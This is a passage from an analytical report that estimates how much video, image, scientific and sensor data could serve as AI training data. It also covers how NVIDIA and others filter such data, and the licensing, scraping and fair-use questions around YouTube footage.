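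China matters most because it has so many of the cameras. China's State Council's *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), a regulation on public-security video, requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days. After that, they must delete footage that has served its purpose, unless another law sets a different period. The minimum applies only to cameras in the public places the regulation lists, such as streets, stations and shopping centres.

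If every operator kept exactly 30 days, about 2.6 × 10^15 seconds of video would be in storage at any moment. That is 65 to 170 times the public stock of 15 trillion to 40 trillion seconds. The footage doesn't accumulate, because each new day replaces the oldest one. To collect a year of it, a developer would have to copy it continuously from millions of separate recorders.

The permanent archive grows only by what people save for longer, such as evidence for the police or an insurer. Its size is:

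cameras × seconds a year × share kept beyond a few weeks

The share of footage that operators save has to be assumed, but even a tiny share would add a lot of video. If operators saved one second in every 3,600, or 24 seconds per camera per day, they would add as much video each year as YouTube has ever gathered. If they saved one second in a million, they would add only 32 billion seconds a year, less than half of what NVIDIA collected for its first Cosmos models.

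### How much of the footage is new

A fixed camera films the same doorway or stretch of road for years, so much of its footage is repetitive. If an hour of well-chosen footage from each camera contained everything a model could learn from it, a billion cameras would supply 3.6 trillion seconds, less than half of YouTube's total. If it took a full day of footage from each, they would supply 86 trillion seconds, more than twice the high estimate for all public video. An hour seems more than enough for a stairwell but too little for a busy junction. Footage from different cameras can also be similar, since one supermarket aisle looks much like another.

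| Surveillance video, 1 billion cameras | Seconds | Compared with all public video | At 22 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in a year | 3.2 × 10^16 | 800–2,100 times | 690,000 trillion |
| In storage, if everyone keeps 30 days | 2.6 × 10^15 | 65–170 times | 57,000 trillion |
| In storage, if everyone keeps 8 days | 6.9 × 10^14 | 17–46 times | 15,000 trillion |
| Saved for good each year, at 24 seconds per camera per day | 8.8 × 10^12 | 0.2–0.6 times | 190 trillion |
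| Distinct footage, at one hour per camera | 3.6 × 10^12 | 0.1–0.2 times | 79 trillion |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of almost 9,000, entirely because of storage and repetition. Any plausible error in the number of cameras would have a much smaller effect.

Newer cameras may widen the gap between how much video is recorded and how much is kept. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) describes cameras that gather data and raise alerts without human involvement. A shop that receives an alert when someone climbs the fence has less reason to store the rest of the day's footage.

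### Cars

Car makers, unlike camera owners, collect footage specifically to train AI. Tesla has the best-known collection. By 2026 its cars had driven 10 billion miles with the company's driver-assistance software, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours. With eight cameras per car, the fleet would have produced about 9.6 trillion seconds of video, slightly more than YouTube holds.

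Tesla keeps far less video than its cars' cameras capture. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says that Autopilot data may flow continuously while the car is in use. But Tesla collects video clips for training only under certain conditions, and each may be several megabytes. A 5-megabyte clip of ordinary high-definition video lasts about 18 seconds. If Tesla took one such clip every 100 miles, which is only a guess, it would have 100 million clips totaling 1.8 billion seconds, or 0.02% of what the cameras captured. Even at one clip per mile, it would have kept less than 2%.

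Throwing away most of the footage is probably sensible. A driving model learns very little from another ordinary minute on a motorway once it has trained on thousands of them, so the useful footage is of unusual events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. Electrek similarly warns that not all driving data is equal, noting that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. This is weak evidence about the data, since a car's safety also depends on its sensors and software, but it does show that collecting billions of miles of data had not been enough to make the robotaxis safe drivers.

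Recordings of robots handling objects are small beside any of these stocks.

### Why 10^18 tokens of astronomy and genomics shrink

The largest figure in the 2024 appendix is for astronomy and genomics. Villalobos and colleagues, citing Stephens and colleagues (2015), write that the two fields produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. At 4 bytes per text token, 4 million terabytes is 10^18 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues describe this as a thousand times larger than their estimates for text, images and video. It is about 460 times the three combined.

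They call the figure a stock, but it matches a single year's output, and it began as a forecast. Elsewhere in their paper, they say that Stephens and colleagues expected genomics alone to produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, which is half to ten times the headline figure.

Two months later, Epoch AI described the same field very differently, putting the genetic data in biological databases at only petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Either sequencing grew more slowly than Stephens and colleagues expected, or laboratories never deposit most of the data they produce.

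The bigger reduction comes from removing redundancy in the data itself. A human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long, and each letter takes two bits to store because there are only four possible letters. A sequencing machine reads the genome in short overlapping fragments, covering each position about 30 times to catch errors, and attaches a confidence score to every letter it reads. The output for one person can easily reach 100 gigabytes. The assembled genome fits in less than 0.8 gigabytes.

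Most of the finished genome is also the same in everyone. Epoch AI notes that at most 0.4% of it varies between people, or about 12 million letters. Storing only those letters takes 3 megabytes, plus some space to record their positions.

| One million people | Size | At 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the sequencing machines | 100 petabytes | 25,000 trillion |
| Finished genomes | 0.8 petabytes | 190 trillion |
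| Letters that vary between people | 0.003 petabytes | 0.8 trillion |

Sequencing a million people therefore yields less than a trillion tokens of new material, about 1/32,000 of the nominal total. Even this is an overestimate, because people share most of their variants with many others, so a second million people would add much less than the first.

Sequencing other species adds more variety than sequencing more people. Epoch AI counts billions of protein sequences and estimates that all biological sequence data, without duplicates, probably comes to tens of trillions of tokens. Most of that must be DNA from microbes, plants and animals, because a typical protein is a chain of about 300 units, and three billion of them would make only 0.9 trillion tokens at one token per unit. If the total were 30 trillion tokens, it would be slightly smaller than the text dataset for Qwen3.

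Epoch AI gives no such figure for astronomy. It left scientific and astronomical data out of its estimate, along with recordings of what people do on their devices. It said only that these might allow further gains.

### Telescopes, satellites and weather records

File size also overstates the amount of training data in the largest new survey of the sky. For that survey, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will take about 1,000 images a night for ten years with a 3.2-billion-pixel camera. That makes 3 million images in 3,000 clear nights, or 19 petabytes at two bytes per pixel. By file size, this is equivalent to nearly 5,000 trillion text tokens. An encoder that turns each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token, as NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 does, would produce 9 trillion tokens. Much of the data is dark sky, and the telescope photographs each patch hundreds of times. Astronomers want those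 repeats so they can look for changes, but most would be nearly identical as training data.

Satellite images are surprisingly few at the resolution that is free to use. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth's land about every five days, with pixels 10 metres across. The land surface covers 149 million square kilometres, which makes 1.5 trillion pixels. At 1,024 pixels per token:

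1.5 trillion pixels ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens for one picture of all land

Ten years of these pictures, 730 in all, come to about 1 trillion tokens. Some of that data adds little new information, because clouds hide much of the ground and places such as deserts change little in five days. Commercial images are sharper. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a single picture of all land would come to 1.6 trillion tokens, more than the whole decade at 10 metres per pixel.

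The token count for weather records depends even more on the method of counting. ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather, describes the atmosphere every hour since 1940 on a global grid of about a million points. That makes 0.8 trillion hourly columns of air. Five quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 37 heights give 185 numbers per column. The record therefore holds 0.8 trillion tokens if each column counts as one token, and about 140 trillion if each number does. The lower count seems more reasonable, because neighbouring points and successive hours are so similar. A weather model also filled in many of the numbers where no station, balloon or satellite took measurements, especially in the early decades.

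Particle physics has the widest gap between production and storage. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, and each large detector saves data from a few thousand of those crossings. If each crossing produces a megabyte of data and the machine runs for 10 million seconds a year, one detector generates 400,000 petabytes a year and keeps about 30. Physicists discard the rest within moments because nearly all collisions repeat well-understood processes. The saved data has no sensible equivalent in text.

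### Medical scans and wearables

Epoch AI judged that medical data was unlikely to expand the stock by much, but its supporting figures cover only protein and genetic sequences. Medical scans could be a larger source. A CT scan is a stack of perhaps 300 images, each of 512 by 512 pixels. Cosmos 3 would use 256 tokens for an image of that size, so a scan comes to about 77,000 tokens. If hospitals perform 300 million scans a year, they produce 23 trillion tokens annually and 230 trillion in a decade, nearly half as much as the raw text on the indexed web.

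At Epoch AI's own rate of 22 tokens an image, the decade comes to only 20 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI's judgement still holds. The lower rate may be the better measure of quantity, since adjacent slices of a liver differ about as little as adjacent frames of a video. But it is a poor measure of value, because a radiologist may be looking for a spot a few pixels wide, and strong compression loses that kind of detail.

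Smartwatches produce long records that contain little information. A motion sensor that takes 50 readings a second in three directions generates about 9.5 gigabytes a year, but a device maker can reduce the watch's data to a few numbers a minute for pulse, movement and skin temperature. A hundred million wearers would produce 53 trillion minutes of data a year, a third of it while they were asleep. At one token a minute, that is more tokens than Qwen3's dataset contains.

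The table summarizes these examples. Apart from the number of cameras and Tesla's mileage, the inputs are round-number assumptions, and any entry could be several times too high or too low.

| Source | Produced | Kept | Who holds it | Text tokens, for what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras, 1 billion for a year | 8.8 million petabytes | 720,000 petabytes at any moment | Police, councils, businesses, households | 57,000 trillion, constantly overwritten |
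| Tesla cars, 10 billion miles | 2,700 petabytes | 0.5 petabytes | Tesla | 0.04 trillion |
| Large Hadron Collider, one detector for a year | 400,000 petabytes | 30 petabytes | CERN and partner institutes | No sensible conversion |
| Genomes of 1 million people | 100 petabytes | 0.8 petabytes as finished genomes | Biobanks and research archives | 0.8 trillion without repetition |
| CT scans, one year | 47 petabytes | Up to 47 petabytes | Hospitals | 2–23 trillion |
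| Rubin Observatory, ten years | 19 petabytes | 19 petabytes | The observatory | 9 trillion |
| Sentinel-2 colour images of land, ten years | 6.5 petabytes | 6.5 petabytes | European Union | 1 trillion |
| ERA5 weather record, five quantities | – | 0.3 petabytes | European weather centre ECMWF | 0.8–140 trillion |
| Smartwatches, 100 million for a year | 950 petabytes | 0.6 petabytes | Device makers | 53 trillion |

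Surveillance video is the only entry much larger than the text on the web, and it is also the only one its owners delete. The scientific archives are permanent, and several are open to anyone, but each is smaller than the web's text by any of these counts.

### Models trained on this data

Developers already train specialised models on several of these sources. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its 2025 model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. The model treats each letter as one token. A letter carries two bits and a text token carries up to 16, so the dataset is equivalent to about 1.2 trillion text tokens.

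Microsoft trained Aurora, a weather model also published in 2025, on more than a million hours of data, or over 110 years. This is longer than the ERA5 record because Microsoft added forecasts and climate simulations to reconstructions of past weather. Aurora became more accurate as its training data became more varied, so weather models can evidently benefit from more than the real record. But much of the extra data came from other computer models, which can produce as much as anyone is willing to pay for, so the number of instruments is a poor guide to the limit on data in a field like this.

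Google trained its Large Sensor Model on 40 million hours of readings from wearables worn by 165,000 people, about ten days each. The model filled in missing readings more accurately as Google added data. At one token per minute, the dataset is 2.4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what smartwatches produce, so wearable training datasets have far more room to grow than text datasets do.

Evo 2 predicts DNA, Aurora predicts the weather and the Large Sensor Model predicts sensor readings. None of them generates English text, so their results don't show whether training a chatbot on genomes or pressure charts would improve its reasoning. Villalobos and colleagues called the benefit of astronomy and genomics data for language an open question.

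## How much is left after duplicates and poor material are removed?

Probably about a tenth of public video is worth keeping for training, but estimates from 3% to 50% are defensible. Developers' published figures vary even more, mainly because they use video for different purposes. NVIDIA kept about 4% of its clips for a model that generates realistic scenes, partly because it removed cartoons and video games that another developer might want. The best share to keep seems to grow with the computing budget, so a developer with plenty of chips and too little data should probably filter less.

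### From raw video to training clips

NVIDIA has described its filtering in unusual detail. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* describes the filtering for the first Cosmos models, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes the stricter filtering for their successor, Cosmos-Predict2.5.

The first step is to cut each video into shots. A model trained on clips that contain cuts might learn that one place can suddenly turn into another. Finding the cuts is hard in heavily edited video. On one set of test videos, the popular program PySceneDetect found 60% of the cuts, and about 60% of the cuts it reported were false. NVIDIA chose a neural network called TransNetV2, which found 77% of the cuts, and about a third of those it reported were false. Some clips therefore still contain a cut. The first pipeline discarded shots shorter than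 two seconds, and the second discarded those shorter than five. Neither kept clips longer than a minute.

For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA split more than 200 million videos into over 6 billion clips, cropped off black borders and then ran a series of filters. The first filter scored how attractive the picture was, and the next measured motion, which can be used to drop static clips. The first Cosmos pipeline identified static clips by estimating how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame, and it also removed clips with jerky hand-held camera movement.

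A third filter looked for overlaid text, such as subtitles and advertising. Text in the scene is harmless, so the first pipeline aimed to keep street names in driving videos. Further filters caught blur, noise and editing effects such as one video playing inside another. NVIDIA's most accurate filter, a model that can answer questions about images, ran last because it takes the most computation per clip.

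NVIDIA then used a model to write captions. In the first pipeline, the model processed eight frames from each clip and wrote 97 words on average. One H100 chip captioned almost two clips a second. At that speed, captioning all 6 billion clips would take about 850,000 hours of chip time, compared with 28,000 hours for 200 million, so filtering first saves a lot of computation.

To remove near copies, NVIDIA compared the clips' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent what a clip shows. Similar clips get similar lists, so two uploads of the same football goal end up close together even if one is blurry. A common measure of closeness for two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

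similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that represent two items, and it equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For part of the *Cosmos 3* data, NVIDIA treated any pair scoring above 0.95 as copies. A much lower cutoff would start to remove material showing different weddings in similar halls.

Comparing every pair among 100 million clips would take 5 × 10^15 comparisons. NVIDIA first sorted its clips into 10,000 clusters and compared only clips in the same cluster, which reduces the work up to 10,000-fold. When clips matched, it kept the one with the highest resolution.

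Finally, NVIDIA adjusted the mix of subjects. The first pipeline used more video of people handling objects and less of landscapes. The second sorted clips into 26 types. Both excluded animation and video games, because objects in them don't have to obey real physics.

| Stage | First Cosmos models | Cosmos-Predict2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 20 million hours | 35 million hours |
| Clips after cutting | Not published | Over 6 billion |
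| Filter for blur, noise and other distortion | Removed the worst 15% | Not published |
| Removal of near copies | Removed about 30% | Not published |
| Clips left for pre-training | About 100 million | About 200 million |
| Share of clips left | 30% | About 4% |

In the first pipeline, the distortion filter and the removal of copies would together have left about 60% of the clips. If the final figure of 30% includes the effect of both steps, the other filters removed about half of the remaining clips.

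The 30% cannot be a share of the 20 million hours, because the selected clips make up at most 8% of that footage. Either much of the footage was in shots too short to keep, or NVIDIA did not run the whole collection through the pipeline. The figures for Cosmos-Predict2.5 are more consistent with each other. Its 6 billion clips average at most 21 seconds, so 200 million clips of that length would contain 1.2 million hours, or about 3% of the raw footage.

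Cosmos-Predict2.5 generated better video than its predecessor, but NVIDIA changed the model's design and training method at the same time, so the improvement is weak evidence that the stricter filters helped. NVIDIA has since relaxed some of them. For *Cosmos 3*, it still rejected static videos and split screens, but in the first stage of training it kept clips with overlaid text, motion blur or compression noise and only labelled the flaws. It applied stricter rules in a later, smaller stage.

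### How other developers filter

*LynnReal-Omni* (2026), which describes another video generator, reports the lowest share kept, about 0.6% of the original data by storage space. The developers usually kept one clip of at most a minute from each source video, which alone discards at least 90% of a ten-minute video. They also wanted each clip to show an event that develops, such as someone preparing to jump, jumping and landing. They removed watermarks and subtitles with the smallest crop that worked, and rejected a clip if that crop would cut off more than a quarter of the picture.

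*Emu3.5* (2025), from the Chinese research institute BAAI, instead reduces repetition by keeping only a small share of each video's frames. Its developers collected 63 million videos, about 790 years of footage, to train a model on frames and transcribed speech. They took one frame from each short scene and a few more from longer ones, an average of 0.27 frames a second. This yields about 6.7 billion frames, roughly 1% of what the same footage would contain at 24 frames a second. Thinning frames this way lets a developer keep a much larger share of videos, but it leaves little information about how things move.

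How strict a filter should be also depends on the stage of training. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) raised the minimum score for visual appeal as training moved to higher resolutions.

*VidaForge* (2026) is the most useful of these for estimating the share to keep, because it also trained models on the clips it rejected. It cut 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips and kept 352,000 (49%) after filtering for quality, motion, text and near copies. It trained two kinds of model from scratch, one that generates video and one that learns to represent what a video shows. Each model processed about 580,000 clips in total, so models given half that many distinct clips went through them twice.

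| Training clips | Distinct clips | Passes | Score for generated video | Accuracy at recognising actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and rejected together | 580,000 | 1 | 60.6 | 16.3% |
| Selected only | 290,000 | 2 | 59.7 | 15.7% |
| Random half | 290,000 | 2 | 59.5 | 15.3% |
| Rejected only | 290,000 | 2 | 59.4 | 15.1% |

The filters identified better clips, since models trained on the selected half beat those trained on a random half. Training once on all the clips worked better still. The differences are small, and for generated video they are close to the variation between runs, but the full set beat the selected half in all three runs on both tasks.

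The training runs were also short, and the generator could not yet reliably produce coherent video. The clips came from an existing research dataset, so even the rejected ones may be better than typical uploads. The experiment still gives a reason not to treat the share of video a pipeline keeps as the share that is useful, because rejected clips can improve a model too.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Share kept |
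|---|---|---|
| *LynnReal-Omni* | Public videos, amount not published | 0.6% of storage |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Over 6 billion clips | About 4% of clips |
| First Cosmos models | 20 million hours | 30% of clips, at most 8% of footage |
| *VidaForge* | 716,000 clips from a research dataset | 49% of clips |
| *Cosmos 3*, video | 3 billion videos of unknown length | 348 million clips, one for every nine videos |
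| *Cosmos 3*, images | 7.8 billion images | 10% of images |

### Filtering images

For *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA kept 767 million of 7.8 billion images. It removed near copies, images with low scores for visual appeal, collages, watermarked pictures, sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, and images with a plain white background, which would include many product photos. NVIDIA did not publish how many images each step removed, and it did not test a model trained on the discarded images.

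*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measured how such filtering affects a model. The researchers started with 128 million captioned images from the web and applied the rule behind the LAION datasets, which keeps an image only if an existing model scores its caption as a good match. About 10% passed. The researchers trained one set of models on these and another on the unfiltered images, then tested both on 18 tasks.

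When each model had processed 128 million examples, those trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average than those trained on unfiltered data. The lead shrank with more training, and after about 450 million examples the models trained on unfiltered data did better. By then the models had gone through the filtered images about 35 times and the unfiltered ones only three or four times.

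### Why larger budgets favour looser filters

The crossover happens because an image teaches a model less each time it appears. The researchers describe this with a formula in which b measures how useful an image is at first and k is the number of times the model has already seen it:

usefulness on the next pass = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

An image's usefulness for training halves every τ repeats. If good images start out twice as useful as poor ones, then after τ repeats a good image is no more useful than a poor one the model has never seen, and the developer should start adding poor ones. A larger computing budget means more passes over any fixed set, so the developer reaches that point sooner. In a test with a different scoring rule, keeping the best 10–20% of images worked best in training runs of 32 million examples, while keeping 40% was the best of the options tested at 640 million.

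Repetition may not be the only reason larger training runs benefit from lighter filtering. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested four levels of filtering on text, with no model reading anything twice. Keeping the top 3% was best below 10^21 FLOP, 10% was best around 10^22 and 30% was best beyond 10^23. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn from noisy but varied text that would only hold back a small one. They estimate that the best share to keep grows with the fourth root of compute. If that trend continued from 30% at 10^23 FLOP, filtering would stop helping at about 10^25 FLOP, far below the 5 × 10^28 FLOP of a run that used all human-written text. This extrapolation is uncertain because it extends a long way from only four filtering levels.

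*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports the same conclusion for web text. Its experiments suggested that when data was scarce and compute plentiful, leaving the data unfiltered worked better than applying any filter.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, tested a common kind of text filter and found no clear link between compute and the best share of data to keep, once it allowed for random variation between training runs. It attributes other researchers' different findings to their reliance on extrapolation. The case for looser filters is therefore strongest where data has to be repeated many times, as it does for a developer who has run out of text. In that case, filters designed for small experiments would throw away too much.

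### What a random upload contains

Most developers do not start with a random sample of the web. NVIDIA chose videos of at least 720p resolution on subjects such as driving and hand movements, so the share it kept after filtering may be higher than it would be for YouTube as a whole.

Zuckerman and McGrady watched videos from their random sample and saw little professional work. They found a great many video games, more religious services than they expected, classified advertisements, condo board meetings, homework, family birthdays and selfies set to music. The median video had 41 views, 4% had none, and only 4% had more than 10,000.

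Omdia finds that the least-watched 99% of YouTube videos draw only 9% of viewing time. A developer that ignored them would be left with 290 million of Omdia's 29 billion videos. At the average length, that is about 25 million hours, which is between the amounts NVIDIA collected for its first two pipelines. At 22 tokens a second, it would be equivalent to about 2 trillion text tokens. Popular videos may be longer than average, but even at several times the length they would add much less than the text developers already have. YouTube is therefore a large source of training data only if rarely watched videos are useful.

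Much online video is probably repetitive or of little use for training. Zuckerman and McGrady suspect that the videos with no views come from phone apps that make it easy to upload something by accident or with little effort, even a single photo. Thousands of recordings of the same video game repeat the same levels. Some accounts are plainly automated. In the hour of TikTok posts that Steel and colleagues collected, the five busiest accounts each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times, and their posts averaged 1.9 views. But those accounts made only 0.28% of the posts, so such crude automation does not explain why most videos have small audiences.

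However, views measure how many people wanted to watch a video, and a model can learn from videos nobody would watch for fun. Zuckerman and McGrady point out that a recording of a board meeting has served its purpose if ten people who missed the meeting watch it. They value such footage as a record of daily life, comparing it to the food scraps and wall writing that archaeologists use to learn how ordinary people lived in Pompeii. A household robot would probably learn more from badly lit footage of a family kitchen than from a polished cooking show that leaves out the washing-up. In the Google DeepMind experiment with 100 billion images, extra data helped most with subjects that are rare in smaller collections.

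View counts are a poor filter for training data. A few hours of footage from a kitchen or workshop that appears nowhere else are worth including even if nobody has watched them. Another copy of a popular clip adds almost nothing. The filters in current pipelines detect copies well, but many also penalise poor lighting and dull composition, which are common in home video.

### AI-generated video

Estimates of how much video is AI-generated can differ a hundredfold because they measure different things. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, found in 2026 that AI-generated videos made up nearly 60% of the TikTok feeds shown to new accounts. Steel and colleagues estimated that at least 0.5% of all posts were AI-generated.

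Kapwing's figure and Steel and colleagues' figure could both be right, even for the same day. Kapwing's describes what TikTok's recommendation system shows to someone with no viewing history, and that system can show the same few videos to millions of people. Steel and colleagues counted every post once, including those that hardly anyone saw. Even 0.5% of a day's 269 million posts is 1.3 million, far more than enough to fill a new user's feed.

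They are for different days, however. Steel and colleagues studied posts from April 2024, when video generators were much worse. They counted only posts that the user or TikTok had labelled as AI-generated, and came across others without a label. The true share in 2024 was therefore higher than 0.5%, and the share of new posts in 2026 is probably much higher still.

For training data, AI-generated video's share of all footage matters more than its share of a feed. That share is probably still small, because roughly nine tenths of the footage on YouTube dates from before mid-2024. AI-generated video will matter more for each new year of uploads.

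AI-generated material can be useful for training. In the second stage of training for *Cosmos 3*, 36% of the images were synthetic, and NVIDIA selected them carefully to cover unusual objects and combinations. Clips that aren't labelled as AI-generated are a danger when they contain physical errors, such as a glass passing through a table, because a model could learn that real objects behave this way.

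### Videos that disappear

Video datasets are often lists of links, some of which stop working over time. YT-Temporal-1B, a research collection published in 2022, listed about 20 million public YouTube videos. When Hwang and colleagues used it in 2026, 17 million were still online, a loss of 15%, or about 4% a year.

TikTok loses posts much faster. Steel and colleagues checked posts from April 2024 and found that users or TikTok had deleted 12% after 26 days and 20% after 215 days. Across the whole collection, about 45% of posts were available to watch, 23% had been deleted, 23% were private, and TikTok was still reviewing 7%. Some of the private posts may never have been public.

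This reduces the public footage TikTok adds. Steel and colleagues measured an average video length of 20 seconds, which supports the figure of 2 trillion seconds a year. Only about 0.9 trillion of that would stay public, which is about as much as YouTube gains. At the 2024 rate, TikTok would need almost seven years of posting to reach the estimated total of 6 trillion seconds. That estimate is probably too high, because the platform was much smaller in its early years. The total for all public video is therefore more likely to be near the bottom of the range of 15 trillion to 40 trillion seconds than the top.

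The YouTube total needs no further deduction because it counts only videos that were public at the time. But a developer who saved videos years ago may have millions that a newcomer cannot get.

### What share to assume

A low estimate of the share left is 3%, roughly what Cosmos-Predict2.5 kept. This estimate suits a developer who wants clean, realistic footage and has plenty to choose from. Some pipelines keep even less. *LynnReal-Omni* kept 0.6%, but it chose to take only one clip per video, so its figure is a poor guide to how much of the rest was usable.

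A high estimate is that about half of the footage is left. This assumes that near copies make up 30% of it, as in the first Cosmos pipeline, and that 30% of the remainder is static, corrupted or empty. *VidaForge*'s results suggest that a model could benefit from nearly all of that half.

The middle estimate is that 10% of the material is left. NVIDIA kept that share of its images for *Cosmos 3*, the LAION rule gives the same share of web images, and the first Cosmos models used at most 8% of their raw footage. Random uploads are worse than the videos NVIDIA collected, which lowers the share, but a developer with a very large budget should accept more flaws, which raises it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to justify changing the estimate. It is lower than the 20% assumed for text, which seems right given how much of a typical video is repetitive.

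| Share kept | Seconds left | Text tokens, at 22 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.45–1.2 trillion | 10–26 trillion |
| 10% | 1.5–4 trillion | 33–88 trillion |
| 50% | 7.5–20 trillion | 165–440 trillion |

At the middle value, public video is equivalent to less than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of text that remain after filtering. These totals still include videos that developers may have no right to use.

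### How often visual data can be repeated

Models that match images with captions tolerate a lot of repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* notes that developers commonly train them for 30 to 40 passes over the data, compared with three or four at most for language models. In the Google DeepMind experiment, ten passes over the same images worked about as well as new images for common objects.

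Part of the reason may be specific to this kind of training, in which the model learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images. A set of n images allows about n² comparisons, so a second pass brings many new ones. A model that predicts the next visual token doesn't get this benefit, and its limit could be closer to the limit for text.

Much less is known about video. *VidaForge* allows a direct comparison of repeated and new clips, because its random half had almost the same average quality as the full set. When a model saw that half twice instead of every clip once, results were about 1.2 points worse for generated video and 0.9 percentage points worse for recognising actions. New clips therefore helped more than a second pass, but no model was trained on the half just once, so the experiment does not show how much the second pass added. Until someone tests more passes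 on larger models, the factor of three used for text is a sensible assumption for video, and a factor of up to ten is plausible for images when the task is to recognise common things.

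## Who may train on it, and what does it cost?

Google can train on most of YouTube, which holds between a fifth and three fifths of all public video. Almost nobody else has clear permission to use that footage. A lab paying recent licence prices could afford about 1% of public video at most, and a lab that used only freely licensed video would have about 0.1%. Court rulings could allow training on far more, but in autumn 2026 American judges were still deciding whether lawsuits over YouTube footage could go ahead.

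### Who controls the stock

YouTube lets uploaders choose a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reuse a video, even commercially, if they credit its maker. At YouTube's average length in 2024, the 32.66 million such videos that Wijngaard and colleagues found would last:

32.66 million × 558 seconds ≈ 18 billion seconds

That is 5 million hours, or 0.2% of YouTube. The true total is probably higher, since the team may have missed some and other sites, such as Wikimedia Commons and the Internet Archive, have free video. But even three times as much would be under 1% of YouTube. Some uploaders put a free licence on footage that isn't theirs, such as recorded television programmes.

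Free photographs are easier to find. Flickr's members have released more than 400 million under Creative Commons licences, though many of the licences forbid commercial use. At 22 tokens each, 400 million photos are equivalent to only about 9 billion text tokens.

Nearly all other public video is under copyright and is hosted on platforms with their own rules. The owners of the biggest platforms also build video generators, such as Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance, Kuaishou's Kling and Meta's Movie Gen. An outside lab that wants their footage would have to ask its competitors for it.

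| Who controls it | Video | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, under a free licence | About 0.02 trillion seconds | Hundreds of millions |
| Copyright owners, on public pages and platforms | 15–40 trillion seconds, mostly on platforms whose owners train video models | At least 136 billion on the open web, and up to 4 trillion on Facebook and Instagram |
| Private holders | About 2,600 trillion seconds of surveillance footage in storage | Most of the 12 trillion saved photos |

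### What YouTube's terms allow

People who upload to YouTube keep their copyright but give YouTube a free worldwide licence to copy their videos and make new works from them. The licence covers the business of YouTube and its affiliates, including Google. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Google was training its models, including Veo 3, on part of the YouTube library. Google said it honoured its agreements with creators and media companies, but did not say how much of the library it used. One percent of the library would be 24 million hours, more than NVIDIA collected for its first Cosmos models.

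Everyone else needs permission. YouTube's terms forbid downloading videos except where YouTube allows it, and forbid automated access except by public search engines. These rules also cover videos with a Creative Commons licence, so a lab may have the right to reuse videos but no approved way to collect them in bulk.

YouTube may struggle to enforce these terms as a contract. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the data-collection company Bright Data. The judge held that X's attempt to control the copying of posts its users held copyright in conflicted with federal copyright law. A platform's technical barriers may therefore protect its videos better than its terms do.

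In December 2024, YouTube gave creators a way to let other companies train on their videos. Creators can allow any company or choose from a list that includes OpenAI, Meta, Apple and NVIDIA, but anyone else with rights in the video must also agree. The option is off by default, so it leaves out people who never open their settings. Those people probably made most of the rarely watched videos that make up the bulk of the stock. YouTube offered no payment when it introduced the option, and it kept its ban on scraping, the automated copying of online material.

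### Scraping and the response to it

The best-documented case of scraping is NVIDIA's. Willison (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, summarises a report by the news site 404 Media based on leaked internal messages. NVIDIA staff were collecting millions of videos, mostly from YouTube, for the project that became Cosmos. One update listed the next week's priorities as cinematic, drone and first-person footage, with some travel and nature. An employee recommended feature films as a source of high-quality fictional scenes. NVIDIA told 404 Media that its work complied with copyright law.

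NVIDIA's pace of one lifetime of video a day comes to about 700,000 hours, if a lifetime is 80 years. That is nearly as much as people upload to YouTube each day. At that rate, the company would have gathered its 20 million hours in about a month.

The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed the speech in more than a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4. A million hours of continuous speech comes to 7 billion to 11 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the largest text datasets of that year.

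YouTube has become harder to copy since NVIDIA collected videos from it in 2024. Zheng and colleagues, whose samples provide the best counts of YouTube's videos, report that the site increasingly slows or blocks automated requests and has changed how it delivers video. Their software now often stops working. They blame this partly on companies that scrape YouTube to train commercial models, and say that recent changes to its access policies are delaying their regular samples.

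### Fair use in the United States

In the United States, a developer may infringe a video's copyright by training on it, and may separately break a law against bypassing digital locks by downloading it.

Developers rely on fair use, a copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges ask, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes judges as starting to agree that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours developers, but disagreeing sharply on other points.

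*AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) lists three rulings on fair use in training as of July 2026. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Another judge, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought such training would usually be unfair, but ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had argued their case poorly. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, lost its case over using material from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool.

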